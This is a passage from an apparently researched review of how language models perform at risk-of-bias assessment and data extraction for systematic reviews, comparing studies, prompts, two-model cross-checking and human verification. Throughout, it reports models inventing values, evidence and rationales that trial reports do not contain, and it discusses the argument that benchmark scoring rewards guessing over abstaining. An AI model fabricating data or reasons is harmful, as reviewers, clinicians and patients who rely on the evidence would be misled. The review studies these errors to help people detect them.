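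In Lai and colleagues, the models did best on the blinding items, where the ratings were fairly evenly split, so the mix of ratings doesn't explain the favourable overall result. It does make accuracy on individual items look better than it is. For missing outcome data, ChatGPT was right 78.3% of the time, when always answering "low risk" would have scored 80%, and the figures imply that it caught only 2 of 12 high-risk ratings.

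The same output can also look good or bad depending on the statistic. When Nyrhi and colleagues tested DeepSeek v3 on the older tool, it had an F1 of 0.92 for identifying trials with at least one high-risk domain, but its kappa was 0.39.

### Protocols and registry entries

Some of the disagreement between models and reviewers about selection of the reported result arises because a model that has only the article lacks the protocol or registry entry. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the reviewers used only the main text, as Claude did, and Claude matched them far more often in this domain than it matched Cochrane. Lacking these documents seems to have little effect on the overall rating. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues found similar agreement whether or not Claude had a protocol or registry entry, although only 16 trials had neither.

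Nyrhi and colleagues found that all four models failed to retrieve public protocols, even after correctly identifying the registration numbers. They then replaced the models' ratings for selective reporting with the human ratings wherever a protocol was missing, and recalculated the overall rating. Kappa for the overall rating went from 0.06 to 0.05 for o3 and from 0.12 to 0.19 for DeepSeek v3. It probably changed little because the models had raised concerns in other domains too, so correcting one left the overall rating unchanged. Kappa for selective reporting rose as high as 0.96 after the replacement, but this was mostly a comparison of the human ratings with themselves.

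### Prompts written by a program

Hand-written prompts worked unevenly, so *Automated Risk-of-Bias Assessment of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2025) used a program called GEPA to write its prompts. For each of the older tool's seven domains, GEPA received 18 training and 12 validation examples, split evenly between low, high and unclear risk. One model rates the examples, and a second reads the results and proposes changes to the prompt. GEPA keeps promising versions and repeats the process. The finished prompt has the model find the relevant sentences before it judges them.

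The prompts were tested on 100 trials from ten meta-analyses in September and October 2025. GPT-5 nano rated the trials, and GPT-5 mini helped to improve the prompts.

| Domain | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequence generation | 79.5% | 0.60 |
| Allocation concealment | 59.1% | 0.30 |
| Blinding of participants and staff | 59.1% | 0.39 |
| Blinding of outcome assessors | 46.5% | 0.19 |
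| Incomplete outcome data | 30.4% | 0.11 |

The method worked well for sequence generation, which trial reports usually describe in a sentence. It failed on incomplete outcome data, where the model gave a "low" rating to only 19% of the trials that people had rated at low risk. The published figures imply that people rated about 71% of trials "low", so always answering "low" would have been more than twice as accurate as the model. For selective reporting, a pair of open-weight models scored 47.3%, although 89% of the human ratings were "low".

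Li, Mathrani and Susnjak also compared their method with three hand-written prompts, including those of Eisele-Metzger and colleagues and Lai and colleagues, by running them all on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The optimised prompts had the highest overall accuracy. They improved performance by 30% to 40% for sequence generation and selective reporting, and did about as well as the others in the other domains. Part of the advantage may come from Li and colleagues counting "probably yes" answers as unclear risk, whereas Lai and colleagues had designed their prompt to treat them as low risk.

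Even the tests published in 2026 used models from the first half of 2025, so none of these scores is a good estimate of what the strongest current models can do.

### Too few "no information" answers, then too many

Šuster and colleagues found that their models tended not to answer "no information" to RoB 2's signalling questions, whereas later models often gave that answer when people had found enough information to answer. This change comes at least partly from the models. Rose and colleagues identify the ChatGPT model in the earlier study as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Chintalapati and colleagues found that, within one set-up, GPT-3.5 Turbo almost never abstained and GPT-4o abstained too often.

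Instructions probably also matter. Gandhi and colleagues told o3 to judge strictly by what the article reported, without extrapolating. o3 rated 17 of the 50 trials at high risk, compared with 11 for their panel and 6 in the meta-analyses, and the panel agreed with only 5 of the 17. Gandhi and colleagues suspect that the instruction caused much of this severity, and that it may have stopped o3 from looking up registry entries even though web browsing was enabled.

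The newer models often failed to make the reasonable inferences that RoB 2 allows. Lai, Lin and Liu describe o3-mini-high giving "some concerns" because a report lacked the words "allocation concealment", where the Cochrane authors had accepted a phrase such as "centralized randomization" as sufficient. In one of the trials in Huang and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet quoted a sentence stating that a psychologist had generated the list with Excel's random-number function, and still answered "no information" on whether the sequence was random. (They also report overuse of "NA", but this means that a question does not apply, which is a separate problem. They removed that option from the prompt.)

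The prompt can't fully explain the models' severity, because models given the same prompt behaved differently. In the RoB 2 test by Nyrhi and colleagues, o3, DeepSeek v3 and Grok 3 flagged 94% to 98% of the trials that people had rated as raising at least some concerns. Gemini Flash 2.0 flagged 47%, and it identified only 5% of the high-risk trials. None of these studies ran one model on the same trials with and without a strict instruction to stick to the text, so it is unclear how much a better prompt would reduce the severity.

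### Correct ratings with unsupported reasons

A model's rating can match the human one even if the model made up its reason. Suppose a report states only that researchers "randomly assigned" the patients. The registry entry adds that a central telephone service made the assignments, so the reviewers rate allocation concealment at low risk. A model given only the report also answers "low risk", but its explanation is that the researchers used sealed, opaque envelopes. The evaluators would score the answer as correct, although the model invented the envelopes. If 70% of the trials in a test had concealed the allocation properly, a model that invented envelopes every time would be 70% accurate.

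Agreement with human judgements can't rule out hallucination. Rose and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is unlikely to be guessing or "hallucinating" because it agreed with the Cochrane authors more often than chance would predict. That result rules out purely random ratings, but they did not check whether the model invented some of its evidence.

Other teams did examine the reasons, but only where the model and the human raters disagreed. Lai and colleagues sorted the 155 wrong ratings in their study. In 89 (57.4%), the model gave the right reason but chose the wrong rating. In the other 66, it missed or misidentified the evidence. In 30 of the 38 errors on sequence generation, the model correctly noted that the report gave no details, but answered "probably yes" when the prompt required "probably no". Lai and colleagues suggest that the word "random" in the report made the models more likely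 to choose low risk.

The paper also argues that researchers can easily spot such mistakes by reading the reasons given for the ratings. They can when the stated reason is accurate and contradicts the rating. If the reason is invented but fits the rating, they would have to check it against the article. The paper reports no check of the reasons behind the study's correct ratings, of which there were about 1,045.

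Eisele-Metzger and colleagues checked the articles, protocols and registry entries for the 18 domain ratings where Claude and the Cochrane authors had disagreed between "low" and "high". Claude had chosen "low" in 16 of these. The researchers agreed with the Cochrane authors on six ratings and with Claude on none, and preferred "some concerns" for the other 12. For a sample of the smaller disagreements, they compared Claude's explanations with the Cochrane authors' but did not check either against the article. In some explanations, Claude assumed that allocation was concealed when the Cochrane authors had found no information about it, or that assessors were blinded when the Cochrane authors stated that the assessors knew the treatment. Other explanations gave a different percentage of missing data from the Cochrane authors'.

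With o3-mini-high, such factual differences were less common. Lai, Lin and Liu attribute 55 of its 74 disagreements with Cochrane to different judgements of the same facts and 19 to different facts. Those 19 are only 6.6% of all ratings, but the rate of factual errors could be higher, because the researchers did not examine ratings that agreed with Cochrane's.

Li, Mathrani and Susnjak's optimised prompts include an instruction to quote the exact sentences behind each rating, so a fuller check would have been fairly easy, but the reported scores cover only the ratings. The closest figure for how often a model's reasons are unsatisfactory still comes from ROBoto2, whose annotators replaced 28.7% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's rationales, some perhaps only because they were incomplete or badly worded.

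## What leads a model to supply a value the report does not give

Models sometimes enter a number where a trial report gives none and the correct entry is "not reported". Researchers have recorded many such cases but have seldom run experiments on the cause. The clearest experimental result is that a model makes more errors when it receives badly converted text. Two other plausible explanations are that developers' scoring rewards guesses and that models fill gaps with what trials usually contain, but the evidence for both is mostly theoretical or indirect.

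### Missing and implied information

In their living review (one that is kept up to date), Schmidt and colleagues cite five studies to link hallucination to missing information, implied information, numerical data and complex descriptions. Two of these, a study by Yun and colleagues and *Jointly Extracting Interventions, Outcomes, and Findings from RCT Reports with LLMs* (Wadhwa, DeYoung and colleagues, 2023), sorted errors into types after the models had made them. This shows which kinds of text are associated with errors. A direct test of the cause would delete a value from a report and ask the same model for it again.

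By definition, a fabricated value is one the report does not give, so the missing information does little to explain why the model fabricated it. An explanation has to show why the model did not answer "not reported".

Some inference from implied information is legitimate. Schmidt and colleagues give the example of a report that describes doses of "10 or 20 mg", where the reader has to supply the unit for the 10. A reader may also have to add up the arms to get the total number of participants, or subtract those lost to follow-up. People disagree about how much to infer. The review cites a 2022 study by Hoang and colleagues in which annotators filled in implied details when information was missing, which made their reference data less consistent. A model scored against such data can lose points for making an inference in one report and for not making the same inference in another.

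Numbers and complex descriptions probably cause more misstatements than fabrications. A figure in an abstract can be the total sample, the size of one arm or an outcome count, and some reports call an arm only "Group 1" without repeating the treatment's name. A model that confuses these figures or arms still gives a number from the report.

### Recognising that an item is absent

To answer "not reported" for the right reason, a model has to establish that the report lacks the item. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 150 trial articles. Two methodologists judged each article against the 37 items of the CONSORT reporting checklist, and a third settled disagreements. Sixteen models then judged the same articles zero-shot. The last column below shows the score a program would get by giving every item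 the same label.

| Label | Share of items | Highest F1 given for a model | F1 for always giving this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequately reported | 69.7% | 0.887 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.82 |
| Missing or inadequate | 15.3% | 0.385 (GPT-5 mini) | 0.26 |
| Not applicable | 15.0% | 0.579 (GPT-5) | 0.26 |

GPT-4o scored 0.166 on missing or inadequate items, so it would have done better by applying that label to everything. (The paper's overall averages don't fit these figures. GPT-4o's macro F1 of 0.521 would require a score above 1 for adequately reported items.)

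The test probably makes the models look worse at noticing missing information than they are. The models were told to list only the items that were missing, inadequate or not applicable, and every other item was scored as adequately reported, so a model that overlooked one of the 37 items was recorded as having found the information. The models also didn't receive the articles' figures and tables. Models scored far higher with the same checklist in *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, which suggests that the set-up affects the scores a good deal.

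The error analysis supports the same conclusion. In the most frequent systematic error, a model correctly observed that the article didn't mention something, such as changes to the methods after the trial began, but then labelled the item "not applicable". Under CONSORT the omission is a reporting failure, so He and colleagues count this label as wrong. On an extraction form, the same observation would have led to the correct answer, "not reported".

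Models also commonly made an error closer to fabrication, citing a passage on how researchers generated the random sequence as evidence of allocation concealment, which is a different safeguard. They had many opportunities to make this mistake because 62.0% of the articles reported concealment inadequately or not at all.

Whether a model reports an absence can also depend on the prompt. In *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models*, Laï-king and Paroubek (2025) asked models separate yes-or-no questions about what trial abstracts reported. The best combination of model and prompt was 85% accurate, while always answering "no" would have scored 70% on the depression abstracts and 52% on the COVID-19 abstracts. One abstract described a programme for children of parents with a history of depression, and the question was whether it mentioned eligibility criteria.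 The model Mixtral answered "no" when the prompt included one or three worked examples. When the prompt included five, Mixtral inferred the criteria from the description and answered "yes", as the experts had. Only the prompt differed, but a single case can't show how often this happens.

### Scoring that rewards a guess

A model may give a value even when it has no support for one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that both stages of a model's development encourage this.

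In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns the patterns of a very large collection of text. Some facts follow no pattern. Nothing in a person's name predicts their birthday, for example, so a model can get it right only if the training text contained it. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for facts like these,

error rate ≥ *s* − *δ* − small corrections

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, and *δ* measures how poorly the model's probabilities match real frequencies. The share of facts that appear once is a good estimate of the share missing from the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

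The mean age of participants in a minor trial may appear once in the training text or never, so if the supplied report omits it, the model is unlikely to have learned it elsewhere. This explains why an answer would be wrong, but not why the model gives one instead of reporting the value as missing.

The second stage, post-training, is supposed to stop confident false answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails because developers aim for high scores on tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. They propose a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer, where *t* is a confidence threshold stated in the question. If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, its expected score is

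*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*.

Suppose an abstract of a phase II cancer trial gives neither the mean age nor any detail of blinding, and that answering "not reported" scores zero for either item. A guess at the exact mean age might have a 5% chance of being right. A guess of "open label" would have about an 82% chance, because about 82% of the trials in the sample collected by Haslam and colleagues were open label.

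| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score, guessed age | Expected score, "open label" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.90 | 0.65 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.80 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 9 | −8.50 | −0.77 |

(The paper gives the penalty at 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

The table also shows a limit of using the proposal for data extraction. A moderate penalty discourages guessing the age but still rewards "open label", which has no more support in the abstract. The rule rewards answers that are likely to be true, but a systematic reviewer needs answers that are traceable to the report. A model that followed the rule perfectly could still supply values missing from the report whenever it was confident enough in its guesses.

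Kalai and colleagues provide good evidence that the incentive exists. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination. It is less certain that this scoring causes fabrication in data extraction, because the paper offers a proof and a survey, not an experiment that trains models under different scoring rules, and none of the ten benchmarks involves extracting data from trial reports. Extraction tests themselves usually count a correct "not reported" as right, so guessing a missing value does not improve the score. One exception is the set of cancer abstracts that Kartchner and colleagues scored against data from full papers, where "not reported" could be correct for the abstract but marked wrong. A team that revised its prompts to raise such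 a score could end up choosing ones that produced more guesses.

A model may still guess when it is allowed to abstain. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if known, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. They add that searching for relevant text doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than an abstention when the search fails. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave definite answers to risk-of-bias questions, often without the relevant passage, which fits this explanation.

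Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, which may add to the pressure to supply a value. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that raters prefer answers that agree with them. If so, asking for the size of the control group could encourage a model to accept that the trial had one, though this is conjecture. The evidence on human feedback is mixed, as Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which such training reduced hallucinations, including common misconceptions.

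Models may have the information they need to abstain. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a study by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models' probabilities matched their accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. It also cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues object that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise print "I don't know". Both claims can be true if Xu and colleagues' definition counts an abstention as a hallucination. The objection matters more for extraction, since a program that always prints "not reported" never fabricates a value. The difficulty is to avoid fabrication while still finding the values the report gives.

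### What trials usually contain

When a model supplies a value that the report doesn't give, the value tends to be plausible, probably because patterns from other trials influence the answer more when the number is missing. This would explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo split the participants in cancer trials equally between groups.

The most suggestive evidence comes from a version of Flan-T5, an open language model, that Wadhwa and colleagues trained further on 1,964 trial abstracts. For each result, the model had to give the treatment, the comparator, the outcome, a supporting passage and the direction of the effect. Wadhwa and colleagues also ran it on abstracts from Trialstreamer, an automatically updated database of about 660,000 trial reports. Schmidt and colleagues report that when the model received papers that weren't trials, it invented the information one would expect in a trial, but they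 don't say how often.

The format of the training examples is another possible explanation, besides expectation. The 1,964 abstracts came with 5,430 results to extract, and the model may never have seen an example where the right output was nothing. It could have learned to give a treatment and a comparator for every paper, whatever the text contains. The test would not have revealed this, because Wadhwa and colleagues left out abstracts with no annotated results. The control-group line in the summary template for GPT-3.5 Turbo may have had a similar effect. In both cases, expectation would still explain which answer the model gave once the format had led it to give one.

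Training a model to tie each answer to a supporting passage seems to help. When Wadhwa and colleagues trained the same model without this requirement, precision fell from 0.75 to 0.49 and recall from 0.48 to 0.36. Precision covers every kind of error, so the drop can't be attributed to fabrication alone.

### Answering without the document

Expectation probably influences a model's answer most when the model has no text to read. In *Using LLM-generated tools to extract information about reporting statistical software*, Forero and Nieminen (2026) gave free versions of four chatbots the database identifiers of five articles and asked which statistical software each article had used.

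| Article | Software used | ChatGPT | Gemini | DeepSeek | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative review | None | R 3.3.0, SAS 9.3 | SPSS 25.0 | R | R, SPSS |
| Narrative review | None | SAS 9.4, R 4.1.2 | SPSS 29.0 | None | None |
| Meta-analysis | OpenMeta[Analyst] | SPSS, R, Python, Stata, SAS | SPSS 25.0 | SPSS | SPSS |
| Randomised trial | SAS 9.4 | SPSS, SAS, Stata | SPSS 26.0 | R | None |
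| Animal study | GraphPad Prism 8.0 | SPSS, SAS, Stata | GraphPad Prism 8.0 | Stata | None |

Fifteen of the 20 answers named at least one program that the article hadn't used, and only three were fully correct. SPSS appears in ten answers, although none of the five articles used it. It was also the most common program in the 1,740 articles that Forero and Nieminen later analysed, with a share of 37.1%. This is consistent with the chatbots filling the gap with the most common answer. Some also added version numbers, which make an answer look as if it came from the article.

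The test is too small to give a rate, and its five articles were chosen to illustrate the problem. It is also unclear whether the chatbots could search the web. Gemini's answer for the animal study was correct, including the version number, which suggests it may have had access to that article, since the identifier doesn't reveal even the type of study. The other answers show that a chatbot can return a specific, wrong value when the honest reply may have been "I cannot open this article." A reviewer whose PDF fails to upload could get the same kind of answer.

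Forero and Nieminen then used chatbots to help write an ordinary program that searches the full text for the names of statistical packages. The program can miss a name or pick up the wrong mention, but it can't return a name that the article doesn't contain.

### Damaged input

A model can also receive a document that lost information when it was converted to text. PDF files often store the position of each piece of text but not the table row or column it belongs to, so a program has to reconstruct the layout. Suppose a table shows that nine people stopped taking drug A because of side effects and four stopped taking placebo. If the conversion drops the column headings, the model receives "Stopped because of side effects 9 4" and may assign the numbers to the wrong arms. If the text ends before the table, or the numbers are in a figure that the program skips, the model receives neither number,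 and any it enters are fabricated because they have no basis in the text it received. A reviewer with the original PDF would see only a wrong number, or perhaps one that is correct by chance.

The best evidence that PDF conversion matters is a small test that changed the input but kept the same model. GPT-4's errors disappeared when researchers supplied selected text instead of using a PDF plug-in. However, selecting the text also made the task easier, and the test doesn't show how many of the errors were invented values.

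Most evaluations can't fill this gap, because only ten of the 117 publications in the living review described using PDFs as input. Schmidt and colleagues also warn that conversion errors can favour articles from large publishers, whose files are better formatted. Extraction errors might then be concentrated in trials from smaller journals, and a spot check of a few well-formatted articles would miss them.

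## Checking by a second model and by people

Cochrane requires two people to extract outcome data independently. A review team can use two language models in the same way and recheck the data wherever they disagree. This catches most fabricated values, because two models seldom invent the same number, but it catches far fewer omissions. It also fails when a badly converted table leads both models to make the same error. A person can also check the output, but researchers have barely measured how many of a model's mistakes people miss.

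### Two models on prostate cancer trials

*Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports that a pair of models reached 94% accuracy when they agreed, and that hallucinations fell from about 2.5% to 0.25%. Both figures come from *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews*, which tested GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus on ten trials of treatments for advanced prostate cancer. The trials had produced 22 publications, and the models had to extract 23 items from each, covering the trial's design, patients and results. The researchers wrote the prompts using five publications and tested them on the other 17, which gave 391 test items. (Some of the 17 reported on trials that also appeared among the first five, but leaving those out did not lower the models' accuracy.)

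A program extracted the text of each article, cut it into overlapping pieces and saved the pages with tables or figures as images. Each model worked through the text and images separately. GPT-4-turbo then combined the partial answers into one set per model, and people compared the two sets. Numbers had to match exactly, but text answers only had to mean the same thing. Where the models disagreed, the researchers used a step they call cross-critique, in which they gave each model the other's answer along with the original text or image and asked it to check.

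| Test answers | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Models agreed at once | 342 (87%) | 94% |
| Models agreed after cross-critique | 25 (6%) | 76% |
| Models still disagreed | 24 (6%) | 18% for GPT-4-turbo, 45% for Claude 3 Opus |
| All answers from one model alone | 391 | 89% for GPT-4-turbo, 90% for Claude 3 Opus |

The 94% therefore covers only the items the models agreed on from the start. If a team ran the procedure without people and took one model's answer for the 24 unresolved items, overall accuracy would be about 88% to 90%, no better than using one model alone.

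The gain in accuracy comes from having a person settle the disagreements. Resolving all 49 correctly would raise overall accuracy to about 95%. If cross-critique resolved 25 of them first, the person would have 25 fewer to check, but six errors would remain.

The drop in hallucinations needs the same caution, because it compares all of a model's answers with only those on which both models agreed. The percentages correspond to roughly nine hallucinated answers from GPT-4-turbo, eleven from Claude 3 Opus, and one that both gave. Most of the others ended up among the disagreements, where they do no harm if a person checks them. Cross-critique then moved about two hallucinations into the agreed answers, perhaps because one model accepted a value that the other had made up.

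About 20 of the 342 answers that the models immediately agreed on were wrong, and nearly all were omissions. Precision for the agreed answers rounded to 1.00, while recall was 0.92. If two models overlook the same value, both return "not reported", which counts as agreement, whereas two fabricated numbers would rarely match. *What level of automation is "good enough"?* found a similar weakness when it merged the answers of three models.

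### Independent and shared errors

Suppose two models each get 5% of 10,000 items wrong. If their errors are independent, both models are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of the items. (The match with the 0.25% hallucination rate above is a coincidence.) Now suppose that 300 of each model's 500 errors come from tables that lost their column headings, and that both models misread those tables in the same way. The other 200 errors are still independent.

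| | All errors independent | 300 errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9,025 | 9,304 |
| One right, one wrong | 950 | 392 |
| Both wrong | 25 | 304 |
| Highest possible error rate where the models agree | 0.3% | 3.2% |

When the models share errors, they agree on about 96% of items instead of 90%, so a reviewer has fewer than half as many disagreements to settle. The output looks more reliable, but about twelve times as many errors can go undetected.

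In the prostate cancer study, the two models' errors seem to have been shared rather than independent. GPT-4-turbo was wrong on about 11% of items and Claude 3 Opus on about 10%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only about four of the 391 items, but they agreed on about 20 wrong answers. Both models worked from the same converted text and images, and GPT-4-turbo assembled both sets of answers. Some items are also probably hard for any model. Giving one model the text and the other only page images would remove one shared cause of error, though the study did not try this.

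A second run of the same model shares even more causes of error, but may help expose fabrications. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* found 92.4% agreement between the model and human reviewers. According to *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, the model gave the same answer in repeated sessions 94.1% of the time, but only 77.2% of the time when the paper did not report the information. An answer that changes between runs is therefore a reason to check whether the report contains the value.

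The two papers also describe the 5.2% error rate differently. The original study reports in its conclusion that 5.2% of the extracted data had errors, whereas the review presents the figure as the rate at which the model fabricated outcome values instead of reporting them as missing. The review may overstate how much of the 5.2% was fabrication.

### Structured prompts

A structured prompt can prevent some errors before checking begins. It defines each item, specifies the format of the answer and includes instructions for when the report lacks the information. In one example from *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2025), a request for "age" is replaced by one for the mean age in years with its standard deviation, to one decimal place, overall and for each group.

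In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, Sercombe, Bryant and Wilson (2025) report that vague steps in the prompt led to widely varying answers while they were developing their tool. The tool also extracted statistical results better when they requested them separately from the rest of the form.

Liu and colleagues tested a much longer structured prompt, with 58 items based on Cochrane's form. They revised it on three trials until Claude 2 got everything right, then used it on ten randomly chosen trials from Cochrane reviews. Claude 2 got 94.77% of 1,873 entries correct and took about 89 seconds per trial. It gave the right event counts and group sizes for both arms in all 57 entries scored. GPT-4 did much worse on such numbers in Yun and colleagues' test, but that test used different trials and prompts.

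Seven fields that track participants, such as the number lost to follow-up or excluded from the analysis, accounted for 222 of the entries and 76 of the 98 errors. A reviewer who knew this in advance could find more than three quarters of the errors by checking 12% of the form. The errors may be distributed differently with another model or form, so a team would first have to check a sample of its own trials in full.

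Liu and colleagues found that detailed explanations of each item worked better than a ready-made form. But they report no score for a simpler prompt on the same ten trials, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed. Their confidence interval, 93.66% to 95.73%, is also too narrow because it treats every entry as independent. For example, Claude got 57 of 59 outcomes right on each of six fields, including the outcome's name, definition and unit. It seems to have overlooked two outcomes, each of which was counted as six errors.

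Telling a model to reason step by step seems to make little difference for simple facts. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, ChatGPT-4o's share of error-free background items rose from 81.6% to 82.2% with this instruction, while Claude 3 Sonnet's fell from 92.4% to 91.0%.

### What a quotation can verify

A prompt can also require the model to quote the passage behind each value. A program can then check that the quoted words appear in the report, and a person can read them without searching the whole article. The invented abstract on knee osteoarthritis, which gives the length of treatment but no ages, shows how much these checks catch.

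| Model's answer | Quotation supplied | Are the words in the abstract? | Does the quotation expose an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age 62 years | "The mean age was 62 years" | No | Yes, a program can detect it |
| Mean age 62 years | "adults with knee osteoarthritis" | Yes | Only if someone reads it |
| 4 people stopped drug A | "four taking placebo stopped treatment" | Yes | Only if someone reads it |
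| Length of treatment not reported | None | – | No |
| 15% stopped drug A | "Nine people taking drug A" and "61 people" | Yes | There is no error, but someone has to redo the division |

An automatic search therefore works well against invented quotations but poorly against other errors. Even a careful reader can have trouble with tables, because a quoted row of numbers doesn't show which column belongs to which arm. For the stroke trial SELECT2, OpenHands CLI could have quoted all four numbers exactly and still have reported deaths in hospital instead of deaths within 90 days. The checker has to compare the passage with both the number and the review's question.

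Some correct values also appear nowhere in the report. In an example from Gartlehner, Claude listed 17 women (40.5%) in the placebo group of a trial of bimekizumab, a psoriasis drug. The report's table gave only the number of men, and Claude had subtracted it from the total. Gartlehner's sample prompt permits such calculations, but a rule that rejected every number missing from the text would have removed this correct answer. It would be more useful to have the model quote the figures it started from and show the subtraction.

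Omissions are the bigger gap in checking quotations, because a model can't quote a passage it has overlooked. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* classified 164 errors by OpenAI's o3-mini. In 83 of them (50.6%), the model had left out information that the source contained. Another 49 were misinterpretations of the prompt or the article, many of which a reader might have caught by checking quotations, and only 14 were invented data. The published categories add up to more than 164, so some errors seem to have had two labels.

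### People checking a model in working reviews

Most tests score a model's output alone, although a review team would normally correct it before using it. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, tested model extraction with human checking in a "study within reviews", carried out during six ongoing systematic reviews. For each article, one group extracted the data in the usual way, without a model. In the other group, Claude (versions 2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet) made the first extraction and a person verified it.

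The two groups extracted 9,341 items from 63 studies. Adjudicators compared the results without knowing which method had produced which version. Gartlehner adds that they checked the published articles to settle discrepancies, and breaks down the errors by type. A major error was one that could lead to wrong conclusions if uncorrected.

| | Claude, then a human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
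| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Sensitivity | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

(Sensitivity is another name for recall.)

Claude with a human check was slightly more accurate overall than people working alone, and a third faster. The difference in major errors was too small to show that either method was safer. Fabrication was the only type of error more common with Claude, at about 75 values compared with about 47 for people alone. This difference is also small, but it is in the expected direction.

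Gartlehner and colleagues also report precision of 99.2% for the assisted method and 98.9% for people. These figures can't include every wrong value as an error, because misplaced, miscalculated and fabricated values made up 3.3% of all items extracted with Claude's help. Precision in the usual sense could therefore not have been above about 96.5% for the assisted method. They probably counted a wrong value as a false positive only when there was nothing to extract, and counted other wrong values as misses.

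The adjudicators checked discrepancies, so if both groups made the same mistake, they would probably have taken the value as correct. The real error rates may therefore be higher for both methods. The confidence intervals also treat the items as independent, although 35% of them came from seven studies of counselling to prevent heart disease. A few unusually clear or confusing articles could have affected the totals substantially.

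The median time per study fell from 113 to 45 minutes in the review on preventing tobacco use, but rose from 60 to 85 minutes in the review on nerve blocks after heart and chest surgery. Gartlehner and colleagues acknowledge that they had difficulty tracking time consistently. A team whose forms are already quick to complete may save no time.

Sercombe and colleagues found a proportionally larger time saving in a smaller test. Their customised version of ChatGPT took an average of 26.6 seconds to extract data from each of 20 studies. A person then spent 13 minutes reviewing the output, whereas extraction by hand took 36 minutes. The studies came from two reviews, one of methods for tracking substance use and one of wellbeing programmes for people in helping professions.

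ChatGPT agreed with the human extractor on 91.45% of fields in the first review and 89.31% in the second. Agreement on statistical results was 77.5%. Its most common error was writing "not specified" when the paper contained the information. When it entered something wrong, it had usually taken real data from another part of the paper, such as the number of participants at the start instead of at follow-up. In 18 fields across the two reviews, ChatGPT was right and the human extractor was wrong.

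These agreement rates describe the output before anyone had reviewed it. Sercombe and colleagues don't report its accuracy after the 13 minutes of review, so they give no measure of quality to go with the time saved. The published percentages imply about 39 fields per study, which leaves about 20 seconds to check each one. That is enough to confirm a country or a sample size, but probably not to search a whole article for a missing result.

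### How many errors checkers miss

Someone checking a completed form can accept a plausible number without finding it in the report, as they would have to if the form were blank. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* describes a related risk, "cognitive offloading", in which researchers who rely heavily on automated tools lose some of their own analytical ability. ROBoto2's annotators rejected many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers, but the study could not determine how many wrong answers they accepted.

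The closest available measurement is the 0.8% of items that were fabricated in the study by Gartlehner and colleagues. These fabrications remained after a person had checked Claude's work. We can't calculate the share that checkers missed without also knowing how many fabrications were in Claude's original output. For example, the checkers missed half if Claude originally fabricated 150 values, but only a tenth if it fabricated 750.

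In the prostate cancer study, Claude 3 Opus hallucinated in 2.76% of its answers. At the same rate, it would have hallucinated about 258 of the 9,341 items in the working reviews. Because 75 hallucinations remained after checking, the checkers would have missed nearly three in ten. This estimate is rough, and the real share could be much higher or lower, because the two studies used different articles and may have defined the errors differently, and Gartlehner and colleagues also used other versions of Claude.

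After the check, about 500 items were still missing, nearly seven times the number of fabrications that got past the checkers. People working alone left out even more, so checking in general has this weakness, not only checking a model's output.

None of these studies tested checkers directly by planting known errors in a model's output and counting how many they found. A trial now under way could come close to this. Its protocol, *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (June 2026), describes a comparison on 100 randomised trials in children. In one team, two people will extract and verify the data. In the other, one person will have Claude Sonnet 4.6 extract the data and another will verify the result.

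The researchers plan to use Claude's output from both before and after the human check. They could compare the two to calculate how many errors the checker corrected and how many remained, although the protocol doesn't list this among its outcomes. They will also give Claude a sample of its own entries, some right and some wrong, to see whether it can find the mistakes. If it misses them, they will tell it which entries to correct, then test it again. As in the earlier study, the adjudicator will not check items on which the two teams agree, so errors shared by both teams could be missed. The researchers have not yet published results.

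For the results that matter most, a team can have one person extract them before seeing the model's version, so that the model's numbers can't sway them. This saves less time than having the person check the model's output.

### RAISE and Cochrane's guidance

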